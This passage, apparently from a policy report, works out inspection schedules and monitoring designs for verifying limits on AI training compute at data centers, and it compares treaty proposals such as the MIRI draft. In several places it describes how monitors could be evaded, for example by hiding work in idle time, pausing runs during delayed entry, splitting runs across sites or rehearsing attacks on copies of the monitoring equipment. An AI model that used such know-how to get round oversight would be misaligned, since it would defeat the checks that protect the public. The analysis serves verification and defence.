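| 100,000 | 0.39% | 600 | 10 hours |
| 1,475,000 (Colossus 2) | 0.026% | 8,800 | 6 days |

The numbers are the same whether the operator runs the job in one burst or spreads it over the month. They depend on the assumptions that the taps record every server all the time, that one server can repeat its part of a job from the stored data, and that hidden work always produces a mismatch. The last assumption is the hardest to meet, since an operator might fit hidden work into time when a server should be idle. Baker and colleagues suggest that taps might also check that most of a group's memory contains what the operator says it does, which would leave less room for anything else.

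### What a monthly visit could cover

If the records are secure, inspectors who come once a month can check the whole month. They would inspect the seals on cabinets and cables, look for new cables that bypass the taps, and review camera footage of anyone who had touched the equipment. They would test the meters with a known training job, then choose the samples to re-run. According to 2021 figures, the IAEA's field verifications averaged 4.5 days. A visit of that length would leave enough time to re-run 600 samples on one server.

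The earlier calculations showed that visits on fixed dates are good enough when the evidence is secure. Inspectors can come on a known day and still examine what happened on the night of the 14th. But monthly visits alone would usually discover a 12-day run too late to stop it.

For anyone to stop a run in progress, the instruments would have to send alarms off the site. An alarm could report only that a particular group of servers has departed from its declared work, which would reveal little about the model or the customer. A resident inspector, or a team close enough to arrive before the run ended, would still have to respond.

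### When an instrument fails

Nuclear inspectors sometimes guard against faults by covering the same material with two independent devices, such as a seal and a camera. Data center inspectors have no material to measure again if an instrument fails, so a second one should already be running.

Any period without a record should count as possible prohibited computing. At a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents, a one-hour gap is enough for 3.6 × 10²³ FLOP. Three such gaps would allow a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, because the operator can resume from a checkpoint each time. Inspectors should therefore add up the gaps over several months. Once the total approaches the limit, the chips should stay off until the instruments are working again or inspectors are in the computer halls.

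Inspectors need to test monitors with real training jobs because some failures are hard to notice. As Kimpson warns, "a quiet monitor is no evidence of a working one". Each side may also suspect the other's equipment. Cankaya and colleagues would use passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a cable without processing the data, so that neither side has to trust the other's chips. Cankaya's broader design adds duplicate processors from different suppliers and compares their results.

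A mismatch could also result from a software bug or a random memory error. If inspectors treated every mismatch as a violation, false accusations could destroy the agreement. But if they dismissed mismatches too easily, an operator who cheated could blame faulty equipment. Cankaya recommends testing the system in advance to learn which errors are common and agreeing on steps for investigating the rest. An inspector might first ask for an explanation, then for more of the stored data, and finally for access to the servers.

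If a host deliberately switches off the instruments, the agreement should require the chips to stop immediately, as it would if the host expelled resident inspectors. Iran could let cameras return months later and still keep the missing period secret. If an AI developer did the same, it might finish its model before the cameras returned.

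## What published proposals for AI agreements provide

Most published proposals for AI agreements call for data center inspections without specifying how often inspectors should visit or how much notice they should give. The few that give figures range from monthly checks of randomly chosen chips to permanent monitoring.

### Monthly samples and open options

In 2023, Shavit worked out an inspection schedule for chips that save snapshots of the weights they are training. Inspectors would check a random sample of each owner's chips in every monitoring period. In the example, the period is 30 days and inspectors want a 90% chance of catching a prohibited run within 30 days of its end.

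Inspectors would read each chip's log, look for tampering, and match the serial number to confirm that the owner hasn't sold the chip. An owner with unlimited physical access can probably defeat a chip's security, but most such attacks damage the chip in ways that are hard to hide. Inspectors could do this work at the data center, or the owner could remove the storage drives and send the servers to a neutral site, which would let a state comply without admitting foreign inspectors to the building.

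The sample size depends on the size of run inspectors want to catch. Shavit assumes that each chip saves a snapshot every ten days on average and performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, the same speed as in the earlier tables. For an owner with 100,000 chips, inspectors would need about 60 samples a year for a run of 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 770 for 10²⁵, and 3,000 for 2.6 × 10²⁴. The FLOP figures count only computation done after a run passes the legal limit, because earlier snapshots are not evidence of a violation. By the same formula, catching a run that goes 10²⁴ FLOP over the limit would take about 7,600 samples a year, or 630 a month.

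Under this design, finishing a run quickly doesn't help an operator hide it. Performing 10²⁴ FLOP takes about 11,600 chip-days, which leaves about 1,160 snapshots whether 390 chips work for a month or 100,000 chips work for three hours. The faster run spreads its snapshots over more chips, so a random sample of chips is more likely to include one that holds a snapshot. But inspectors would usually find the faster run only after it had finished. Shavit suggests that inspectors who want an earlier warning could set their own threshold well below the legal limit and sample chips on a rolling basis.

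Shavit also estimates the staff needed to monitor ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching training runs of about 10²⁵ FLOP would take 232,000 samples a year. If each inspector checked 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The IAEA had 280 in 2021. A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would require about ten times as many inspectors as the 10²⁵ limit.

In 2024, Wasil and colleagues compared ten ways to detect violations, from satellite images to chips that report their own misuse. They list periodic visits, challenge inspections and resident inspectors as options for data centers, but set no frequency for any of them. They call New START's 18 inspections a year a "suggestive precedent" for counting hardware. They also want warning of a violation before a state gains a meaningful advantage from it. That standard implies a minimum inspection frequency, which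 they don't calculate.

### Instruments first, visits second

Scher and Thiergart distinguish two jobs for inspectors. The first is locating chips, which inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centers, counting the chips there and installing cameras to show that none leave. The second, verifying that known chips aren't doing a large training run, is harder. The executive summary of their report doesn't include a schedule of visits for either job.

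Scher and Thiergart expect that a state breaking a ban on large runs would try to hide a run by splitting it among several sites. Inspectors might therefore have to monitor data centers with as few as 5,000 chips, which would leave less time for each visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest slow connections between groups of chips (128 to a group in one example). These would reduce the inspectors' work, but inspectors would still have to check that nobody had added a faster cable.

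Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification that are largely independent of one another:

- security features built into the chips
- taps on the network between chips
- sensors that measure power use and similar signals
- programs for whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

Any layer, if complete, could verify compliance by itself, so the system would not depend on a single method. People would have to install and guard the devices, but none of the layers consists of routine visits. The summary doesn't specify how often people would need to come.

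Baker and colleagues think states could probably get around the three technical layers until researchers make substantial progress on them. The other three need little new technology, but their effectiveness is hard to predict because it depends on how loyal the people involved are and how well they lie. An agreement signed soon would have to rely mainly on those three or on inspectors with much wider access.

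*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) puts data center inspections last in a five-phase plan for an international AI agency. The agency would first compare companies' published safety policies with their conduct and test remote monitoring. For example, a regulator could send a cryptographic puzzle to a randomly chosen chip, and a late answer might mean the chip was busy with an undeclared run.

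Belfield would limit on-site inspections to the largest clusters. Inspectors might check only a few randomly chosen chips or racks, to see whether anyone had tampered with the remote monitoring. The plan sets no frequency or notice period. It is less suited to an agreement between rivals, because Belfield thinks the agency would more likely consist of American allies, without China. The agency would aim to help members develop advanced AI safely, not to stop them from developing it.

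### Continuous verification in the MIRI draft

The November 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would require states to accept "continuous on-site verification of total chip usage" at every site with more than 16 H100-equivalents. A technical body would choose the methods, which could include inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, features on the chips, and re-running declared work. The draft therefore requires continuous verification but not resident inspectors. In their commentary, Scher and colleagues say that, with current technology, verification would probably require either continuous on-site monitoring or keeping the chips off.

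The draft turns that choice into a rule. If the technical body can't get enough assurance about how a site is using its chips, the operator must power them off, and inspectors or instruments must keep confirming that they are off. This gives operators a good reason to cooperate with monitoring, and an idle data center is much easier to verify than a busy one. But the United States and China, the first members of the agreement's Executive Council, would each have a veto over the technical body's decisions, so either could apparently block an order to shut down its own chips.

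Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal with permission. The developer would have to submit the code, the data and an estimate of the total computation, and use only training methods from an approved list. Inspectors representing both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can perform 10²² FLOP in 17 minutes, so any site that trained models regularly would need both countries' inspectors close by. The rule might therefore lead to resident inspectors even at sites monitored mostly by instruments.

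The draft also sets deadlines for keeping track of hardware:

| Duty | Deadline |
|---|---|
| Move all groups of more than 16 H100-equivalents into declared sites | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Submit the first register of chips, with locations, serial numbers and connections | 120 days after the agreement takes effect |
| Update the register | At least every 90 days |
| Announce a transfer of chips, at home or abroad | At least 14 days ahead |

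The technical body must approve every transfer, and inspectors may watch it. Broken chips count as working until someone destroys them under supervision.

Updating the register every 90 days would be too slow by itself. Colossus 2 quadrupled its capacity in eight months, equivalent to growing by about two-thirds every 90 days. Because transfers must also be notified, the technical body could work out the new run times before the extra chips arrived.

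Inspectors must also be able to reach the sites. Scher and colleagues suggest that every site should be within 12 hours of an airport with scheduled international flights. Twelve hours is long enough for a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents to complete four runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. The rule would make it easier to replace staff and equipment, but inspectors who set out after an alarm would usually arrive too late.

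### Who can order a challenge inspection

The MIRI draft allows up to 20 challenge inspections of suspected sites per country each year. The host must let the team in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. During the wait, officials from another state may watch the site and search people and vehicles leaving it. These searches make the delay acceptable when inspectors are looking for hidden racks of chips, but they do much less to protect evidence of a training run, which the operator could erase without leaving the building.

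Every challenge inspection needs the Council's consensus, so as long as the United States and China are the only members, each can block inspections on its own territory. The proposal by Scher and colleagues partly makes up for this by having both countries run their own verification efforts, using their intelligence agencies and everything the technical body learns. Either country could then discover a violation without the Council's permission, though it might not be able to send inspectors to confirm it.

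*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published alongside the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has the same training limits and much of the same wording, including continuous verification and the power-off rule. But a new international agency would do the inspecting, under a council of 15 states. Five seats would go to the permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten to elected members.

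Under Article X of the *If Anyone Builds It* proposal, a majority of the council can approve a challenge inspection, so no state has a veto. The 24-hour deadline and the limit of 20 inspections a year are the same as in the MIRI draft. The inspected state must still accept the team's members, which could give it another way to delay the inspection unless both sides have agreed on a list of inspectors in advance.

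The two drafts also treat information and permits differently. MIRI's technical body would pass everything it learned to the United States and China. The agency in the If Anyone Builds It draft would keep information about declared runs to itself unless it found a violation. That would protect companies' secrets better, but other states would have to trust the agency's judgment. For runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP, a developer could treat a run as approved if the agency didn't respond within 30 days, although the agency could extend the deadline. This process wouldn't require an inspector to be present, but it might delay a one-day run by a month.

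### Automatic alarms and inspectors inside companies

In June 2026, Andersson Sundén and colleagues at Uppsala University proposed a new inspectorate that would begin with remote monitoring. A global network would collect data on electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud services, and any measurements companies volunteered. Inspectors would visit after an anomaly, at a state's request, or for routine checks at the most important sites. The plan doesn't specify how often routine checks would happen or how much notice inspectors would give.

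Its most original feature is that an anomaly in computing activity could start a challenge inspection automatically. Andersson Sundén and colleagues point out that states have avoided demanding such inspections when the suspected violator had a powerful ally. An automatic trigger would remove the need for a public accusation.

They leave the sensitivity of the trigger for later work, but it would affect how long an allowance of challenge inspections lasts. If power meters raised 37 false alarms a year across 100 sites, as calculated earlier, and every alarm led to a challenge inspection, a country with that many sites would use up an allowance of 20 by about mid-July. The inspectorate would need a first response that doesn't count against the allowance, such as asking the operator for records.

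Choussat and Khoja proposed "whole-lab inspection" in August 2026. American and Chinese inspectors stationed in the other country's AI companies and data centers could question employees, examine hardware and direct AI agents to search internal records for possible violations. The proposal gives no staffing numbers, working hours or notice periods.

This much access would allow rules that can't be written as limits on FLOP. Inspectors could find the jobs using the most computing power and check whether they were part of research on more capable AI. They could also limit how long AI agents work without supervision, or restrict further training to approved subjects such as medicine.

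Choussat and Khoja argue that none of this requires new technology, because companies already keep extensive logs for their own use. But a government could order staff to leave a secret run out of those logs. Inspectors on site could compare the logs with the hardware and with what employees tell them. These checks would make a secret run involving hundreds of ordinary employees very risky, but they would be less effective against a small, carefully chosen team with its own servers.

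### The terms side by side

A dash means that the proposal sets no terms on that point. For Scher and Thiergart and for Baker and colleagues, it means only that the proposal's summary sets none.

| Proposal | What inspectors verify | Who inspects | How often | Notice | Resident inspectors | Main instruments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shavit | Rules on runs above a chosen size | A government or international body | A sample of chips each period (30 days in the example) | – | No | Chips that log weights |
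| Wasil and colleagues | Limits on training and on data centers | National or international inspectors | – | Short for challenge inspections, with no figure | Optional | Chips that log activity |
| Scher and Thiergart | Chip locations and a limit on large runs | International inspectors | – | – | – | Cameras, slow connections, re-running of work |
| Baker and colleagues | Rules on models, data and code | States | – | – | – | Chip features, network taps, sensors |
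| Belfield | Safety standards for the largest runs | An international agency | – | – | No | Remote checks of chips |
| Scher and colleagues | A ban above 10²⁴ FLOP, or 10²³ for further training of existing models | The United States, China and a technical body | Continuously, plus up to 20 challenge inspections a year | 24 hours for challenge inspections | Possible, and likely at first | Cameras, meters, chip features, re-running of work |
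| If Anyone Builds It | The same ban | An international agency | Same | Same | Possible | Mostly the same |
| Andersson Sundén and colleagues | Terms of a future AI treaty | A new international organization | – | – | – | A remote monitoring network |
| Choussat and Khoja | Limits on automated AI research and further training | The United States and China | Continuing access | – | Yes | Companies' own logs |

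### Why the proposals differ

The choice between occasional and continuous inspection depends first on how far inspectors can trust the hardware. Shavit's proposal can rely on monthly samples because the chips store the evidence until inspectors check it. Scher and colleagues don't think today's chips are secure enough for that. They cite an estimate that developing ideal chip security against capable states that fear getting caught would take two to five years, though weaker versions might be ready in months.

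Resident inspectors would require far more staff. By the earlier calculation, keeping four positions filled around the clock at one data center takes about 24 people, so Shavit's 232 inspectors could staff fewer than ten sites. An agreement might therefore begin with resident inspectors at the largest sites and withdraw some of them as chips became more trustworthy. But if testers later found a serious flaw in the chips, the inspectorate would need those people back quickly.

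Authors also disagree about how much intrusion states will accept. Belfield worries that inspections could expose trade secrets and points out that American drug companies lobbied against a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s. Choussat and Khoja, who think states can steal those secrets anyway, accept far more intrusion.

The MIRI draft allows more automated monitoring and less physical access for foreign inspectors at sensitive facilities, including military sites. Scher and colleagues admit that intelligence agencies and armed forces may not want any monitoring. This is a serious weakness because a government planning a secret run would probably choose such a site. If inspectors get less access there, the monitoring instruments have to be better than elsewhere, or the chips should stay off.

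How often inspectors need to visit also depends on how strict the limit is. Belfield's plan covers training runs above about 10²⁶ FLOP, the threshold in American rules at the time, which Belfield expects to rise. Only a few companies could carry out such runs, perhaps once or twice a year each. Scher and colleagues would set the limit a hundred times lower and ban runs above it. On 100,000 H100-equivalents, a run takes 12 days to reach the higher limit and three hours to reach the lower one.

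Faster data centers have weakened the case for occasional checks, even at the higher limit. Colossus 2 could now reach that limit in 19 hours. Belfield's inspectors could still find tampering that left marks, but they would be very unlikely to arrive at the largest sites during a run.

### What governments have agreed to

As of December 2026, no government had agreed to let another country's inspectors check its data centers for prohibited training. The international AI agreements made in 2026 cover other matters.

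American companies have made the closest commitment. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. These deadlines implement the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that the law firm Arnold & Porter describes in *What's In A Name?* (November 2026).

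These audits differ from inspection by another state. The company chooses and pays the auditor, which may make the auditor reluctant to report something damaging. A treaty inspector would work for and report to a rival government or an international body. The audits also give China no right to see what American companies are doing, and the United States no access to Chinese data centers. Because the commitments are voluntary, a company could withdraw without breaking a treaty.

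An auditor of a company's internal controls also has a different task from an inspector looking for a secret training run. The auditor might confirm that the company has a safety team and follows its own procedures, while the inspector would need to account for the chips and find out what they had been computing, even if the company and its government were both trying to hide it. Good audits could make later inspections easier if they led companies to keep complete records of their chips and training runs.

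According to Choussat and Khoja, on July 28, 2026, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. OpenAI and Anthropic officially endorsed the message. But only the US and Chinese governments, not the companies, can give Chinese inspectors a treaty right to enter American data centers and American inspectors the same right in China.

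## Choosing a schedule for a given data center

An inspecting body can work out a schedule for each data center in seven steps:

1. Take the lowest limit that applies at the site. An agreement may set a lower limit for further training of existing models than for new ones.
2. Divide that limit by the speed of the site's chips to get the shortest run that would reach it. If the site could share a run with other sites, count their chips too.
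3. Subtract the time it would take to stop the run. The remainder is the longest acceptable delay in detection.
4. Find out whether trustworthy records of the chips' work would survive until the next visit.
5. Choose the pattern. With such records, fixed dates are enough if the gap between visits is no longer than the acceptable delay. Without them, visits have to be random and more frequent. If stopping the run would take longer than the run itself, visits can't work and the site needs continuous monitoring.
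6. Set the notice period. Inspectors who have to catch a run in progress should give none, but those who read secure records can announce a visit days ahead.
7. Add up the visits and staff for all sites and compare them with the treaty's quota and the inspectorate's budget. If they don't fit, slow down the connections between chips, move the chips or switch them off.

A run is legal until it passes the limit on total computation, so inspectors who arrive before then may find no violation. The agreement therefore also has to require developers to declare their runs. Scher and colleagues would require a report before any run above 10²² FLOP starts. Inspectors could then treat an undeclared run as a violation after 1% of the computation needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

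### How much warning a response needs

The examples below allow a week for the response, which is fast for governments. They took most of a month to settle the dispute over the X-ray machine at Votkinsk. An off switch, which Koopmanschap and Barten found in four of the eight proposals they compared, would be much faster. If inspectors could use one on their own authority, the acceptable delay would be almost as long as the run.

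A different deadline applies if a government mainly fears that a rival will overtake it. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two countries that have paused advanced AI development, with one six months behind the other. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader can respond by restarting its own program. To respond in time, the leader must detect the violation and restart before the follower catches up, which takes 12 months at the start of Gan's example. Inspectors who read secure records once a month could easily meet that deadline, even at a site that can finish a prohibited run in three hours.

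But restarting a race doesn't remove the model the rival has already trained. If the agreement is meant to prevent anyone from building a dangerous model, as the draft by Scher and colleagues is, inspectors have to work to the shorter deadline and stop the run.

A slow response can also make an agreement end sooner. In Gan's model, the less time a country has to respond, the more monitoring it takes to deter cheating, and neither country will pay more for monitoring than it gains from cooperating. Both countries can support the agreement until month 18.9 if the leader can restart immediately, but only until month 10.9 if restarting takes two months. Gan chose the costs and payoffs for illustration, so the direction of the effect is more informative than the dates.

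### When to rely on records

Records justify a relaxed schedule only if they cover every chip that could join a run, are kept for longer than the gap between visits, and reveal any later changes to them. Many sites would meet this standard only in part. According to Cankaya, network taps on a data center's outside connections would cost less than 0.01% as much as the data center, but taps inside it would probably have to be phased in. Until the internal taps are working, inspectors should schedule visits as if there were no records.

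Even a data center with well-protected records should get some random visits. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* warns that an operator could secretly practice attacks on a copy of the monitoring equipment. A few unannounced visits a year would let inspectors check that the real equipment is still intact.

### Three sites under two limits

The table uses the same speed per chip as before. The random visits give inspectors a 90% chance of arriving early enough to stop the run, assuming they recognize any run they walk in on. With fixed visits, inspectors always find the run in time, because pausing it doesn't remove it from a secure record.

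| Limit | H100-equivalents | Shortest run | Time to detect it | Random visits a year, no trusted records | Fixed visits a year, trusted records | Suitable pattern |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 1,000 | 12 days | 5 days | 170 | 73 | Frequent visits by a local team |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10,000 | 28 hours | None | No number is enough | No number is enough | Continuous monitoring, with a team nearby |
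| 10²⁴ FLOP | 100,000 | 3 hours | None | No number is enough | No number is enough | Continuous monitoring, with residents |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 1,000 | 3 years | 3 years | 1 | 1 | A yearly visit |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 116 days | 109 days | 8 | 4 | Random visits, or fixed ones with trusted records |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 100,000 | 12 days | 5 days | 170 | 73 | Residents |

Under the strict limit, visits cannot stop a run at the two larger sites because it would finish before a week-long response did. With trusted records, monthly visits would still reveal every run, which might deter an operator or warn a rival, but stopping a run would require instrument alarms and someone authorized to shut down the chips immediately. A team within a few hours' travel could respond to alarms from several sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents, but a site of 100,000 needs responders in the building.

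Continuous monitoring on this scale may not be ready. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an AI auditing framework whose highest level combines short-notice inspections with continuous monitoring designed to detect active deception. The researchers who proposed the framework consider that level "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". If they are right, a strict limit would mean keeping the chips at the largest sites switched off for now.

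The smallest site under the strict limit (1,000 chips) and the largest under the higher limit (100,000 chips) would each take 12 days to reach its limit, so both need 170 visits a year. A short-notice visit to a Soviet missile base cost $50,000–100,000 in 1990, and at that price 170 visits would cost $8.5–17 million. At Scher and colleagues' price for H100s, that is 27–54% of the value of the smaller site's chips but at most 0.5% of the value of the larger site's, so the two sites need different solutions.

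A local team would make it practical to inspect the small site. Two inspectors spending a day on each of 170 visits would use 340 working days a year, roughly the capacity of two full-time staff. Alternatively, Scher and colleagues would let the technical body require a country to move its chips to fewer sites, and owners could keep using them remotely. Inspectors would have fewer places to watch, but combining ten sites of 1,000 chips each would cut the shortest run from 12 days to 28 hours unless the connections between the groups stayed slow.

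At the site with 100,000 chips, 170 visits a year would need fewer staff than a resident post, but that schedule could soon become useless. If the site doubled in size, the run would take less than six days and finish before a week-long response did. Residents also guard against overestimating the inspectors' skill, since a team that recognized only half of the runs would need 340 visits a year.

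A government that only wants to deter cheating could make far fewer visits. If the penalty is three times the gain, a 25% chance of detection is enough, which takes 21 random visits a year instead of 170, or one instead of eight. But about three-quarters of the runs that operators attempted anyway would succeed. Similarly, in Gan's example, a 32% chance of timely detection deters a secret program, but one that went ahead anyway would succeed 68% of the time. Deterrence alone is therefore a poor standard for a model that could cause a catastrophe.

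### Combining patterns across a country

Suppose a country has five sites of 100,000 H100-equivalents, twenty of 10,000 and a hundred of 1,000, none with trusted records. Under a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors could live at the five largest sites and make eight random visits a year to each medium site and one to each small site.

Every site should also get one fixed visit a year for a full inventory and equipment service. These jobs don't depend on surprise, and they go faster if the operator has prepared the paperwork and planned to switch off some of the chips. The fixed visit also guarantees that inspectors see every site each year. If small sites got only one random visit a year on average, with each date drawn independently, about 37 of the hundred would get none that year.

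The staff estimates below assume 24 people for each resident post, two inspectors for one day on each random visit, and four inspectors for five days on each yearly inventory. They leave out travel, managers and technicians.

| | Limit of 10²⁶ FLOP | Limit of 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Sites with residents | 5 | 25 |
| Random visits a year | 260 | 17,000 |
| Fixed visits a year | 125 | 125 |
| Resident inspectors | 120 | 600 |
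| Visiting inspectors | 16 | 194 |

The stricter limit requires about six times as many inspectors, and almost all of its random visits would go to the hundred small sites. By comparison, Andersson Sundén and colleagues count about 3,000 IAEA verification activities a year worldwide. Trusted records would allow 7,300 fixed visits to replace the 17,000 random ones, and sharing response teams between medium sites would reduce the number of resident inspectors.

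Belfield's plan to inspect only the largest clusters is reasonable under the higher limit, where a site with 1,000 chips would need three years to complete a prohibited run. Under the strict limit, the plan would leave a hundred sites uninspected that could each complete a prohibited run every 12 days.

An inspectorate can't fill all these posts on the first day. Scher and colleagues suggest one possible order for bringing chips under monitoring, with sites that have more than 100,000 H100-equivalents covered in the first ten days and those with more than 10,000 in the next thirty. Resident posts could open in the same order. Starting with the largest sites would give states more time to hide chips at smaller ones, as Scher and colleagues acknowledge.

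### Signs that inspections are failing

An agreement should specify what happens when inspections start to go wrong, so that inspectors don't have to negotiate each response. The thresholds here are suggestions.

| Sign | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Delays at entry | Two unexplained delays in a year | Station inspectors at the site |
| Gaps in instrument records | Enough missing time for half a prohibited run, or one week if that is shorter | Install a second instrument and add random visits; switch off the chips if the gaps continue |
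| Visits on predictable dates | 24 visits in a row on weekdays | Have an outside body draw new dates, and hire staff for nights and weekends |
| A site without visits | 13 months since the last visit | Inspect it next; switch off the chips if the host refuses |

An innocent delay, such as a lost key, should be unrelated to what the chips are doing, so inspectors can compare the site's power use during delayed and prompt entries. If power use repeatedly falls while inspectors wait at the gate, the operator may be pausing a run, and inspectors should examine the records for those minutes first.

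The threshold for missing records depends on the site. With 10,000 H100-equivalents and a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP, half a prohibited run takes 14 hours. With a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, it takes 58 days. That is too long to leave equipment unobserved, so the one-week maximum applies.

Random visit dates would sometimes cluster by chance. Eight random visits would all fall between Monday and Friday about 7% of the time, so that pattern would prove little. For 24 visits, the chance is about 0.03%, so the most likely explanation would be that inspectors prefer office hours. An operator could notice the pattern as easily as an auditor.

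A refused visit should lead to more than another request. According to the website Hiroshima for Peace, the IAEA's Director General reported in September 2022 that the agency had had no access to the Yongbyon nuclear site, or anywhere else in North Korea, since April 2009. A data center could complete many runs during a 13-year delay. Switching off the chips puts the burden of the delay on the host. A refused visit also shouldn't count as one of the year's challenge inspections.

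### When to recalculate

A schedule can become inadequate within months. The table starts with the site that has 10,000 H100-equivalents, a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP and no trusted records, and changes one condition at a time.

| Change | Shortest run | Random visits a year |
|---|---|---|
| None | 116 days | 8 |
| The site doubles its chips | 58 days | 17 |
| The limit falls to a third, after a year of better training methods | 39 days | 27 |
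| The limit falls to a ninth, after two such years | 13 days | 140 |
| The limit falls by a factor of 7.2, after one breakthrough | 16 days | 93 |
| The limit falls to 10²⁴ FLOP | 28 hours | No number is enough |

When the run is shorter, the number of visits rises more than proportionally because the response still takes a week. Cutting the run from 39 days to 13 reduces the time for detection from 32 days to six.

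Inspectors should recalculate before an operator switches on new chips, using the advance notice of transfers that the agreement requires. They also need their own evidence of construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* found that activity visible from space did not always match companies' announcements, and concluded that official timelines, permits and company publications are not enough on their own. Baker and colleagues suggest design checks during construction, similar to those at nuclear plants, to make sure a new building has no hidden rooms for undeclared chips.

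As training methods improve, the limit has to fall to keep the same protection, and inspectors have to revise every schedule based on it. Scher and colleagues expect the size of the chip clusters that need monitoring to shrink by a factor of three each year, unless research slows. More small sites would then need visits, and Koopmanschap and Barten warn that satellites may miss sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

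Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computation needed for training by a factor of 7.2. Their draft would let the head of the technical body change a limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk, though the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it. An inspectorate would therefore need enough reserve staff to open temporary resident posts at short notice.

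The inspection schedule needs regular review even without a sudden change. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the chemical weapons inspection rules of 1997 still largely work, whereas AI capabilities change in cycles of 6 to 24 months. A review every 90 days would coincide with the chip register updates that Scher and colleagues propose.

The deadline can also shorten while a site stays the same. In Gan's model, computing capacity keeps growing during the pause, so the follower's catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start to 8.6 after a year and 5.7 after two. If the follower started cheating after one year and inspectors took ten months to notice, they would meet the original 12-month deadline, but the follower would already have caught up.
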